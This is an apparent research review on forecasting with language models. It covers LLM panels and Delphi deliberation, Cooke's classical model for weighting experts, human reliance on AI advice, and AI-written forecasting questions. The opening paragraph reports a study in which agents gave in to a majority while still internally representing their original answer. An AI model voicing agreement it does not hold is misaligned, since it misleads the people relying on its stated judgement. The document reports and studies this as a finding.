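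An agent that changes its answer may not have changed its judgement. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity on factual questions and found that agents that had given in to a unanimous majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. Hiding the original answer from one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, raised its rate of giving in from 8% to 89%. A Delphi prompt should therefore include the panellist's own earlier estimate and reasons along with the panel summary.

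### Does deliberation make forecasts more accurate?

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) is the most direct test. Groups of three models forecast 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus' spring 2025 tournament for bots. Each model answered alone, read all three forecasts with their reasons, and then answered again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others used three copies of one of these models. Members either all received the same background information or each received part of it. The table gives the log loss of the group's median forecast, where lower is better.

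| Group | Information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The only significant result wouldn't survive a correction for four tests, which would require a p-value below 0.0125. The contrast between mixed groups and groups of copies is somewhat more convincing. When everyone had the same information, deliberation improved the mixed groups by 0.020 and worsened the groups of copies by the same amount. That difference of 0.040 is roughly 2.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of groups as independent. The paper reports 606 groups of copies, but its test statistics fit 202, so the test had less power to detect harm from deliberation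 than the larger number suggests.

The split information made no visible difference, apparently because it was of little use. It came from summaries of Metaculus comments, and models that received it forecast no better than models that didn't. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when panellists have different and useful information.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. Their system, InfoDelphi, runs a panel of agents on one model. A search algorithm ranks the documents about a question by relevance. Every agent gets the top half, and the rest are dealt out in turn, so each agent also has documents that no other agent has seen. The agents then exchange arguments and the documents they cite. They never see one another's probabilities or the panel's average, because Li and colleagues think these numbers act as anchors and can't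 show which document caused a disagreement.

InfoDelphi's Brier score was 13% better than the strongest competing method's on 250 Polymarket questions, and 18% better on 231 questions from the FutureX benchmark. In one example, agents with identical evidence all relied on the same misleading document and got a Brier score of 0.46, meaning their forecast was 68 percentage points from the outcome. When the evidence was split among the agents, one that had formed its own interpretation corrected the panel, and the score was 0.07.

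Giving every agent all the documents removed most of the gain, but varying the shared portion between 30%, 50% and 70% made no significant difference. This fits the earlier results on correlated errors. It also fits a theoretical result, cited by Li and colleagues, that debate between agents with identical information doesn't raise their expected accuracy from one round to the next.

Part of InfoDelphi's advantage may come from its last step, which pulls the average forecast towards 30%. The step halves the distance to 30% for averages above it, so 60% becomes 45%, and cuts the distance by a fifth for averages below it. Li and colleagues chose these values by looking at the Polymarket questions, which inflates the Polymarket result, but they applied the same values to FutureX.

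*Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a similar finding from reasoning tasks, where debate was no more accurate than independent answers when researchers combined the answers from each in the same way. Together, the tests suggest that rounds of feedback help when panellists have something different to contribute because they run on different models or have read different documents. A panel of personas that share one model and one briefing has neither advantage.

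None of these panels gave its members different wordings of the question, the obvious defence against a shared misreading. An analyst could give each of the five personas a different paraphrase of the ransom question at no extra cost. Rotating the paraphrases over five runs, so that every persona answers every version, would separate the effect of wording from that of persona. Lorenz and Fritz paid $11 for GPT-5.1's ransomware panel, so five runs would cost about $55. If the first-round estimates clustered by wording, the analyst would know the question was ambiguous before a mediator averaged them.

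## Can Cooke's classical model decide which models and prompts to trust?

An analyst who asks several models the same question in several wordings must decide how much weight to give each answer. Most of the panels so far weighted every answer equally. The risk analyst Roger Cooke described another approach, the classical model, in a 1991 book. It tests all the experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't, and gives more weight to those who do better. According to Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, an expert can be a person, a computer program or a combination of the two, so a particular model with a particular prompt could count as one.

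### From quantiles to weights

For each seed question, an expert gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of an uncertain quantity. For a company's revenue next quarter, these might be $8 billion, $10 billion and $13 billion. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many seed questions, the true values should fall into a good expert's bins in about those proportions.

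The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how far the counts depart from those proportions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula. If there are N seeds, s_k is the share of true answers in bin k, and p_k is the probability of that bin, then

T = 2N Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k).

T is 0 when the shares match the probabilities and grows as they diverge. If the expert's quantiles are right and the seeds are independent, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a variable with this distribution would be at least as large as the expert's T. This is a p-value, but the method uses it as a score out of 1 and doesn't reject experts for a low score.

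Here are two invented experts who have each answered 20 seeds.

| | Below the 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% quantile | T | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected counts | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 16.4 | 0.0009 |

A's 90% intervals contained 18 of the 20 true answers, as expected, while B's contained only 11. Nearly all of B's large T comes from the nine answers that fell in the two outer bins, where only two were expected.

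An expert could do well on this score with very wide intervals, so the second score, information, rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If r_k is the share of this range that bin k covers, the information score for the question is

I = Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k),

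and the expert's overall score is the average across questions. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Halving the width of the interval therefore roughly doubles the score. The true answer matters only if it stretches the range, so an expert can be highly informative and wrong.

The weight is the product of the two scores. If A's intervals are typically as wide as the first set and B's as narrow as the second, A's product is 0.97 × 0.55 = 0.54 and B's is 0.0009 × 1.15 = 0.001. Dividing each by their total gives A 99.8% of the weight and B 0.2%. B would need to be about 1,000 times as informative as A to get the same weight, but information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three.

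The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. In the optimised version of the method, the analyst scores the combination on the seeds as if it were another expert, and picks the cutoff that gives it the highest product score. This usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight, though the others still affect the result slightly because their quantiles help to set the range.

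An analyst could instead search for the weights that make the combination look best. Cooke rejects this because such weights often don't reflect how well each expert did, and because experts could distort their answers to influence the outcome. With the cutoff, experts get the best long-run score by stating what they believe.

### How much 20 seeds can tell apart

The example was easy because B was so overconfident. Suppose a third expert's 90% intervals catch 80% of true answers, so that the 20 answers split 2, 8, 8 and 2 across the four bins. T is then 1.8 and statistical accuracy is 0.62, which is fairly high for an expert whose intervals miss twice as often as they should. With 100 seed questions in the same proportions, statistical accuracy would fall to 0.03.

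The scores of good experts also depend largely on luck. Each score is a p-value, so a perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. If two such experts had independent results and equal information scores, one would get at least twice the other's weight half the time. Hanea and Nane give an example with ten seeds in which two experts' quantiles are identical except for four medians, and one expert scores 0.83 while the other scores 0.39. They advise against treating such a gap as meaningful, but the weights are proportional to the scores, so the first expert would count for about twice as much.

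*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* reports that Robert Clemen (2008) thought the method probably needs more than the ten seeds many studies use. It also cites Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's (2015) calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke accepts that ten seeds reveal only gross differences, but replies that gross differences are common. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) scored 530 experts from 49 studies and found that 73% had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, which supports his reply. The method can therefore pick out badly overconfident experts, but it divides the weight among the rest partly by chance.

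### Does it beat a plain average of people?

Cooke compares performance weights with equal weights in 58 studies from 2006 to 2021. The performance-weighted combination had better statistical accuracy in 45 studies, a better information score in 56 and a better product of the two in 53. These results are in-sample. The same seeds were used to set the weights and to score the combination, which favours the performance weights.

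Some of that advantage depends on how accuracy is measured. Rongen and colleagues repeated the comparison with five measures. On Cooke's own measure, equal weights averaged 0.32 and optimised performance weights averaged 0.55. The optimised weights averaged only 0.39 on Cooke's measure when they were derived from a different measure, which uses the exact position of each true answer within the expert's distribution. Without the cutoff, weights from either measure did about equally well (0.40 and 0.43). Performance weights did better than equal weights on all but one of the measures, and that one rewards experts for being underconfident, so it isn't much of an objection.

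A fairer test sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the combination on the others. Cooke reports that performance weights and equal weights differed in such tests across many studies, with a p-value of about two in ten million. The gain from performance weights is mostly in information. According to Rongen and colleagues, they give narrower distributions on new questions without losing statistical accuracy. Clemen also found them narrower, but less well calibrated than equal weights. Others found the two about equal. Hanea and Nane note that equal weights often do as well when the user wants only a best estimate, and that the case for performance weights rests on forecasts of uncertainty.

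Cooke also describes a test of whether the differences between experts are just noise. It shuffles the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times, and compares the real panel with the shuffled ones. If the differences were noise, each panel's average accuracy would fall at a random percentile of its shuffled results, and the 58 percentiles would add up to about 29. They added up to 44, nearly seven standard deviations higher. Experts' records do differ by more than luck, although Cooke estimates that the differences may be pure noise in a fifth to a quarter of the studies.

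In a study of political violence, equal weighting gave better statistical accuracy than performance weighting. None of the 15 experts who answered every seed question scored above 0.001, but the equally weighted panel scored 0.44 and the performance-weighted combination scored 0.13. Each expert was overconfident in a different place, so averaging their distributions spread the probability widely enough to cover the truth.

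Two smaller comparisons also gave mixed results. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to forecasts that an IDEA panel had made about the Great Barrier Reef. They found that the weights could improve the combined forecast, but concluded that nobody can know in advance whether they will. They see the main benefit as having evidence for whichever combination the analyst chooses, including equal weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* describes a clinical trial with a single group of experts. Equal weights, Cooke's weights and a SHELF meeting all beat the individual experts, and the SHELF meeting did best.

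The optimised cutoff looks like the weakest part of the method. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seeds and measured their errors on new questions. Performance weights without a cutoff had 13 to 19% less error than equal weights. With the optimised cutoff, the error was at most 6% lower than with equal weights, and sometimes slightly higher. The cutoff can leave only one or two experts with any weight, which gives up most of the benefit of averaging.

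### Treating each model and prompt as an expert

Rongen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Colonna and others that used the classical model to combine models of the COVID-19 epidemic, treating each model as an expert. With language models, each pairing of model and prompt would naturally count as an expert. Five models with four prompts each would make 20 experts, and asking each expert 20 seed questions would take 400 calls. The method suits language models in one respect, because they can answer many seed questions without fatigue. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 and call 100 infeasible for people, but a language model can answer 100 in minutes.

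Overconfidence is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain eight of 20 true answers, a hit rate close to the best that Hobor and colleagues found for models' 95% intervals. If the misses are evenly split, its statistical accuracy is about one in 700,000. A second model whose intervals contain ten of the 20 scores about one in 7,000, a hundred times as much. If the two are equally informative, the second model gets 99% of the weight, even though its intervals miss half the time and it did better on only two more seeds. Hanea and Nane warn that equal weights are a much better choice for panels like this, where everyone scores badly and one member gets nearly all the weight. But equal weights worked for the political violence panel because its members erred in different places, and language models' errors overlap much more. It would be safer to start by widening each model's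 intervals on one set of seeds, then weight the models on another.

The format is another difficulty, since most of the forecasts discussed so far are probabilities of yes-or-no events. Cooke's book includes a version for these, but Hanea and Nane say that it needs many more seeds, has hardly ever been used and isn't in the standard software. An analyst could ask for a date instead. If a model puts its 5% quantile for OpenAI's S-1 filing at February 1, 2026 and its median at August 1, and the analyst spreads the 45% between those dates evenly, the chance of a filing before March 15 is 5% + 45% × 42/181, or about 15%. That figure depends on the even spread. Rongen and colleagues removed some of the quantiles experts had given and tried to recover them from the rest, but neither an even spread nor a smooth curve did so reliably.

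The other option is to score the probabilities directly, with the Brier or log score. Cooke objects that such scores can rank a badly calibrated forecaster above a well-calibrated one. For example, suppose two forecasters each give 30% to half of the questions and 70% to the rest. The first forecaster's events happen 30% and 70% of the time, respectively, so that forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. For the second, none of the 30% events and all of the 70% events happen, which gives a better score of 0.09. However, the second forecaster separates the events perfectly but is too cautious, which recalibration can fix. For models that hedge, the direct score seems the better guide, as long as the analyst recalibrates afterwards.

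### A test on exam questions

The closest test with language models takes this second route. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, call their method Cooke weighting, but it uses neither of Cooke's scores. Models gave a probability for each option on multiple-choice exam questions. A fifth of the questions served as seeds. For each subject, the program averaged the log of the probability a model had given to the right answers, and called this S. The model's weight was then

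w = exp(S) / Σ exp(S),

where the sum runs over all the models. This makes the weight proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right answers.

These weights are much more even than Cooke's, which often go almost entirely to one expert. On the harder exam, MMLU-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 had average log scores of −0.61, −0.78 and −1.15. Similar scores on the seed questions would give them 41%, 35% and 24% of the weight.

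The table compares the weighted panel with an equally weighted average and with the best single model. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all answer options, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Panel | Method | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Brier, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading companies' models | Best single model | 93.8% | 87.8% | 0.233 |
| | Equal weights | 93.9% | 86.0% | 0.225 |
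| | Weights from seeds | 94.0% | 88.0% | 0.201 |
| The same three and four others | Best single model | 93.5% | 88.0% | 0.231 |
| | Equal weights | 92.1% | 83.8% | 0.277 |
| | Weights from seeds | 94.3% | 87.8% | 0.231 |

The weights helped most on a panel of seven models of uneven quality, where they added 2.2 points of accuracy over equal weights on the easier exam and 4.0 on the harder one. On the harder exam, though, the best single model did as well as the weighted panel. The weighted panel made fewer confident mistakes than that model (1.8% of questions against 3.3%), but so did the equal-weight average. Adding the four extra models also worsened the weighted panel's Brier score from 0.201 to 0.231, so the flat weights did not fully offset their effect.

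The gains were largest when Zheng and Zhang planted bad experts. In one test, they combined three real models with five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. Equal weights got 67% of the economics questions right. Using one weight per model for all subjects raised this to 85%, and using a separate weight for each subject raised it to 89%. Faults this blatant are easy to find with seed questions, but real models' faults are unlikely to be so clear-cut.

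Giving each model a separate weight for each subject improves accuracy only when there are enough seed questions. In the seven-model panel, with five seed questions per subject, separate weights gave 85.9% accuracy on the harder exam, compared with 86.5% for one weight per model. With 50 per subject, they gave 87.4%, compared with 86.8%. A forecaster with few resolved questions should therefore start with one weight per model and split the weights by topic once more questions have resolved.

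Exam questions have settled answers that a model may already know, so the study shows little about forecasting skill. Every model also received the same prompt, so the study does not show whether such weights can be used to choose between prompts.

### Choosing seed questions for a language model

Seeds are useful only if good results on them predict good results on the target questions. Hanea and Nane prefer seeds that are predictions from the same field as the targets. For example, if the target is the vaccination rate in 2030, an analyst might ask in November about the rate in an official report due in December. Seeds should also have the same format as the targets, because experts who are good at one kind of judgement may be poor at another. They should not test memory. Hemming and colleagues add that at least two people who know the field should check the questions, and that seeds should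 be neither easy to guess nor too hard for an expert to form a reasonable view.

For a language model, "unknown to the expert" means the answer must postdate the training data and be missing from any news the system can find. Otherwise a model can earn a high weight by remembering answers, which seems to have made the commercial models look better than they were in Douven's test. Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem, as Eliseev and Seleznev's test with false dates showed. The safest seeds are questions that are still open when the models answer them, but the analyst has to wait for the outcomes, and a company may replace the model in the meantime. Seeds that resolve within weeks shorten the wait but are less like a target question that is years away.

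The seeds also need to be nearly independent, so models' ability to answer many of them helps less than it seems. Suppose all 20 seeds are about share prices on the same day and the market crashes. Most of the true answers will fall below every expert's median, and even a perfectly calibrated expert will look badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations with 100 strongly related seeds, published in October 2026, up to 68% of calibrated experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, when only about 5% should.

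Calleo's simplest correction replaces N in the formula for T with an effective number of seeds, the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information. In three published studies of violence and of oil and growth, 21 seeds were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, 18 to about 13, and 20 to about 11. If the 20 seeds in the worked example were equivalent to only 11, B's T would fall from 16.4 to 9.0 and B's score would rise from 0.0009 to 0.029. A's score for statistical accuracy would then be about 34 times B's, down from about 1,000 times.

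Asking more questions of the same kind hardly helps. If the surprises in every pair of seeds have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds gives more information than about 15 independent ones. A model could answer 1,000 questions about share prices overnight, and the analyst might learn less from them than from 30 questions about unrelated subjects. Related seeds can also distort the out-of-sample tests. If an analyst splits them at random, both halves contain the same surprise, so an expert who happened to be right about the crash looks good in both. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds on the same side of the split.

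The correction is uncertain because it depends on which seeds the analyst treats as related. For the 21 seeds in the political violence study, reasonable choices gave effective numbers of seeds from 8 to 15. The correction didn't improve the combined forecasts in Calleo's simulations. The uncorrected scores were too low for every expert, but they still ranked the bad experts lowest. The correction matters most when the analyst uses the score itself, for example to decide whether a prompt is bad enough to drop.

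### Errors that weights can't remove

Weights can reduce a framing error only if some prompts consistently make it more than others. An instruction that reliably harms forecasts, such as the Bayesian procedure that worsened the Brier score by about 0.03 in Schoenegger and colleagues' test, should show up after a few hundred seeds. Differences between paraphrases are harder to detect because the same wording may raise the forecast on one question and lower it on the next. Even if one wording caused no such shifts and an ordinary wording caused shifts as large as those in the invented OpenAI example, the difference would take nearly 2,000 independent seeds to reach two standard errors. An analyst is better off averaging the paraphrases and using the weights to choose between models and between instructions.

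Averaging first also avoids giving duplicates too much weight. The classical model scores each expert separately and does not adjust for overlap between them. If one model enters the panel under ten prompts and an equally good model enters under one, the first gets about ten times as much total weight.

A weighted average, like a plain one, keeps any error that all the experts share. If every forecast is five points too high, the weighted average is too, whatever the weights. The shared error may be a lean towards Yes that every prompt causes, a wrong figure in a news summary that every model receives, or a misreading like the one most of the personas made about the average ransom. The seed questions can't reveal the last two errors, because the wrong figure and the ambiguous phrase occur only in the target question.

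A shared lean, by contrast, would affect the seeds too. It can show up in the raw scores but not in the weights, because dividing by the total discards how well the panel did as a whole. If the true answers fall below the median for nearly every expert, either all the experts are aiming too high or something the seeds have in common made their outcomes unusually low. Calleo shows that a single set of seeds can't fully separate these explanations. Choosing seeds from unrelated fields and different months makes a common surprise less likely. To check whether the lean comes from the wording, the analyst can ask the models each seed question in two opposite forms, such as how many of 50 companies will file on time and, in a separate chat, how many will not. If a model's two medians add up to more than 50, the excess can't come from a surprise in the outcomes.

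## What happens when people forecast with a model's help?

Many people who consult a model still choose the final number themselves. They may notice a misreading that a whole panel of models shares, but they may also adopt a model's error.

### A good assistant, a bad one and a weak one

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 online participants in November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of that year, such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. They randomly assigned each participant one of three chat assistants. Two were GPT-4 Turbo, one told to work like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control was an older, weaker model told not to forecast.

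The table gives each group's error in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question. One of the six questions, about bitcoin, had an outsized influence, so the table also shows results without it.

| Error (lower is better) | Weak control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Mean, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
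| Median, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Median, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

In the planned analysis, the superforecasting assistant cut the mean error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. The bitcoin question asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power. Some participants seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin, and those with the overconfident assistant did so less often. Without that question, the reductions were 41% and 29%, and the superforecasting assistant was significantly better. The researchers decided to exclude the question after seeing the data.

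It is surprising that the overconfident assistant helped at all, since its own forecasts were between 13% and 471% too high. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that the assistant probably kept some people from giving answers of the wrong order of magnitude while making typical answers worse. Without the bitcoin question, the median error, which a few wild answers can't move, was nearly twice as large with the overconfident assistant as in the control group. Taking the median of a group's forecasts already deals with wild answers, so the assistant would mostly make the forecasts of an analyst who does this worse.

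The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether the control group's weak model helped or hindered forecasters. It found no sign that less skilled forecasters gained more, although three short probability questions are a limited measure of skill.

The results come from 2023 models, which forecast worse than human crowds. Schoenegger and colleagues compared this with chess, where a person working with a computer had an edge for about ten years before computers became better on their own. Now that the best systems forecast about as well as professionals, it matters more whether a person improves the model's forecasts.

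### Does the person still add anything?

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot with 77 people in Berkeley, who worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts. The questions came from Polymarket and resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams had access to one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming later sorted the people in those teams by how they had used the model.

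| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly copied the model | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The 42 people with a model averaged about 0.136, hardly better than people without one and much worse than the models alone. The nine who reasoned with the model did best, but their score of 0.038 was slightly worse than the market's 0.035, although Ming says they matched or beat it. They also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. People with those traits forecast better without a model too, so the pilot can't separate the effect of the working style from that of the person.

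The people who copied a model's forecast should have scored about as well as the models, but they did worse than even the weakest of the four (0.071). Each person asked in their own words, which may have produced worse forecasts than Ming's standard query. The nine who checked a guess did worse than someone who always answers 50%. If they typed the guess into the chat, it may have acted as an anchor and skewed the model's answer. The pilot tested neither explanation.

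Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a fixed rule on more data. A person and a machine answer a yes-or-no question independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. When each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

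h² + 2hm(1 − h).

For h = 0.70 and m = 0.75, this gives 80.5%, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. At the same h, the machine does better alone once its accuracy passes about 84.5%. Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six datasets, including 422 questions from ForecastBench. It beat the three-person vote in all six with 28 to 44% fewer human judgements, but it never beat the machine alone. The rule therefore suits cases where a person must approve the answer.

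### Do people anchor on the model's number?

Researchers use the weight of advice to measure how far people follow advice. It equals (F − I)/(A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Someone who starts at 20%, sees a model's forecast of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. That is about the right weight if the adviser is as accurate as the person and their errors are independent, but people typically give other people's advice a weight of only about 0.3.

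In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate on screen. The AI's estimate influenced the experts' second estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and more under time pressure. This probably exaggerates the AI's influence, because people rarely reproduce an estimate exactly after two weeks. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct first judgement for a wrong AI suggestion.

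People also rely on AI advice in other tasks. In Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people playing a city manager made forecasts, saw advice and forecast again. When the advice came from two AI sources, they gave their own estimate only about a third of the weight. If both sources ran on the same model, the other two thirds would depend on that one model. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people gave the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. The paper estimates that someone 50 points more confident in their own judgement, on a 100-point scale, gave the AI about 0.14 less weight.

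These results don't prove that people are anchoring. A person who agrees with the AI may have adjusted too little from its number, or may have decided to defer to it unless there is a clear reason not to, as Collins notes in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* A better test would show two groups the same reasoning from a model, but with forecasts ten points apart.

Advice can still suppress justified doubt. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received wrong advice said "I don't know" 16 percentage points less often, and the share of questions they answered correctly was 18 points lower. They were also more confident. Higher stakes didn't measurably reduce the loss of accuracy.

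### Own estimate first, model first, or reasons without a number

No experiment seems to have compared these three designs on the same forecasting questions, so the case for each rests on evidence from related tasks and some arithmetic.

Recording people's own estimates before they see the model's can make the combined forecast more accurate. Suppose ten people and a model each have a typical error of 10 points, and all the errors are independent. A person who gives the model half the weight cuts their typical error to 7.1 points, the lowest that any weighting can achieve. If all ten do this, the average of their forecasts still contains half of the model's error, and its typical error is 5.2 points. If they forecast alone and the analyst averages all 11 forecasts, the typical error is 3.0 points. Real people's errors overlap, which narrows the gap. With a correlation of 0.2 between people's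 errors, the typical error is 5.7 points for the first method and 4.9 for the second.

Showing people the model's forecast first takes less of their time, but leaves no independent human estimate to average with the model's or compare with the final answer. It may also influence their forecasts more, as the listing price influenced estate agents who saw it before valuing a house.

Explanations don't fix people's overreliance on models. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a language model's explanations made people rely more on its predictions without improving their accuracy or calibration. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with them (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

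Withholding the model's answer looks more promising. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, when it was wrong. This difference didn't appear when the model helped with parts of a question and people didn't see its answers.

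Ming tried something similar in forecasting, with a model that responded with questions instead of answers. Of the 30 people who used it, 30% reasoned back and forth, compared with 21% in the main pilot, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. People who would otherwise have copied a model's answers did no better than people without a model. Everyone disliked it, rating their satisfaction 1 to 2 out of 10.

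Human forecasts can also help models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' forecasts improved by 17 to 28% after they saw the median human forecast. It also cites a study in which mixed groups of people and models beat groups of only people or only models.

If people give models too much weight, human crowds may stop being a separate source of information. Spiro tested for this using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. After allowing for movement towards the true outcome, the community's forecast moved about 2% of the distance towards later model forecasts, with an interval from −3% to 7%. This is only weakly reassuring, because the comparison ended soon after ChatGPT's launch and had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

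### Who writes the question?

Models increasingly write the forecasting questions too. The FutureSearch system that supplied the 1,499 questions in Bosse and colleagues' study started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, which model agents with web access turned into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents rated each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether a program could resolve it. About one in nine drafts remained after filtering and the removal of duplicates.

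An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the surviving questions by hand. Three needed annulling, for an estimated annulment rate of about 4% (95% interval 1 to 8%), compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The automatic resolver made four mistakes, an error rate of about 5% (2 to 10%). Checking a question took the expert 13 minutes, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

In two of the four mistakes, the system swapped Yes and No. If 2% of outcomes are swapped, a forecaster who correctly gives 5% to events that don't happen gets a Brier score about 0.018 worse. That is nearly half the gap between ordinary people and superforecasters. In the other two, the system resolved questions it should have annulled. The Gemini 3 Pro agents that did most of the resolving would have annulled nothing, partly because they accepted search snippets without checking the source.

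Questions can also be ambiguous even when few are annulled, because a resolver can pick one reading and settle the question without noticing the other. Expert forecasters judged 12 of 149 questions (8%) ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another 25 trivial.

Good Judgment's question writers are less impressed. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, asked four chatbots for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Gemini's questions depended on exact casualty figures being available. Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions but gave no way to measure them. Grok often wrote questions that could resolve only long after the fighting ended, too late to help policymakers.

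Adler, who writes questions for a living, doesn't report how many were good or bad, so the exercise doesn't give an error rate. It is consistent with Bosse and colleagues' results, since their system also discarded most of its drafts. The filters could catch Gemini's and Claude's mistakes but are less likely to catch Grok's, because a question can be clear and still be useless to the person making the decision. By summer 2026, Good Judgment was using AI to generate questions, with people checking its client work.

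A badly worded question distorts both the human's forecast and the model's. If both misread it in the same way, their forecasts agree, and a rule like the confirmation tree accepts the answer. If they read it differently, the gap between their forecasts looks like a disagreement about the world, as it did when human experts and model personas forecast two different kinds of average ransom. Collecting independent estimates first makes such gaps visible, so an analyst who finds a large one should check the question's wording before averaging.

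### Dividing the work

| Step | Who does it | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the topic and deadline | Person | Adler's examples of useless questions | Nobody has measured how often questions fit the decision |
| Draft the wording | Model, with a person approving | Bosse and colleagues' annulment rate | The rate applies only to filtered questions |
| Split the question and gather evidence | Model | Sub-questions improved a model's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 | Outdated or wrong figures can mislead everyone |
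| Make first estimates | Person and model, separately | The arithmetic of shared errors | No direct test of the order in forecasting |
| Discuss | Person, with the model's reasons before its number | Subtask experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* | The questions were not forecasts |
| Combine | Formula | Averages beat most models that combined forecasts | The right weight on people is unknown and may be falling |
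| Resolve | Model, with a person checking a sample | About 95% accuracy | Too few annulments |

The best way to divide the work between people and models may also depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which automated forecasts did best for short horizons in uncertain conditions, while human input helped for long horizons in stable ones. The experiment doesn't show who should have the final say when the horizon is long and conditions are very uncertain, as is the case for many decisions.
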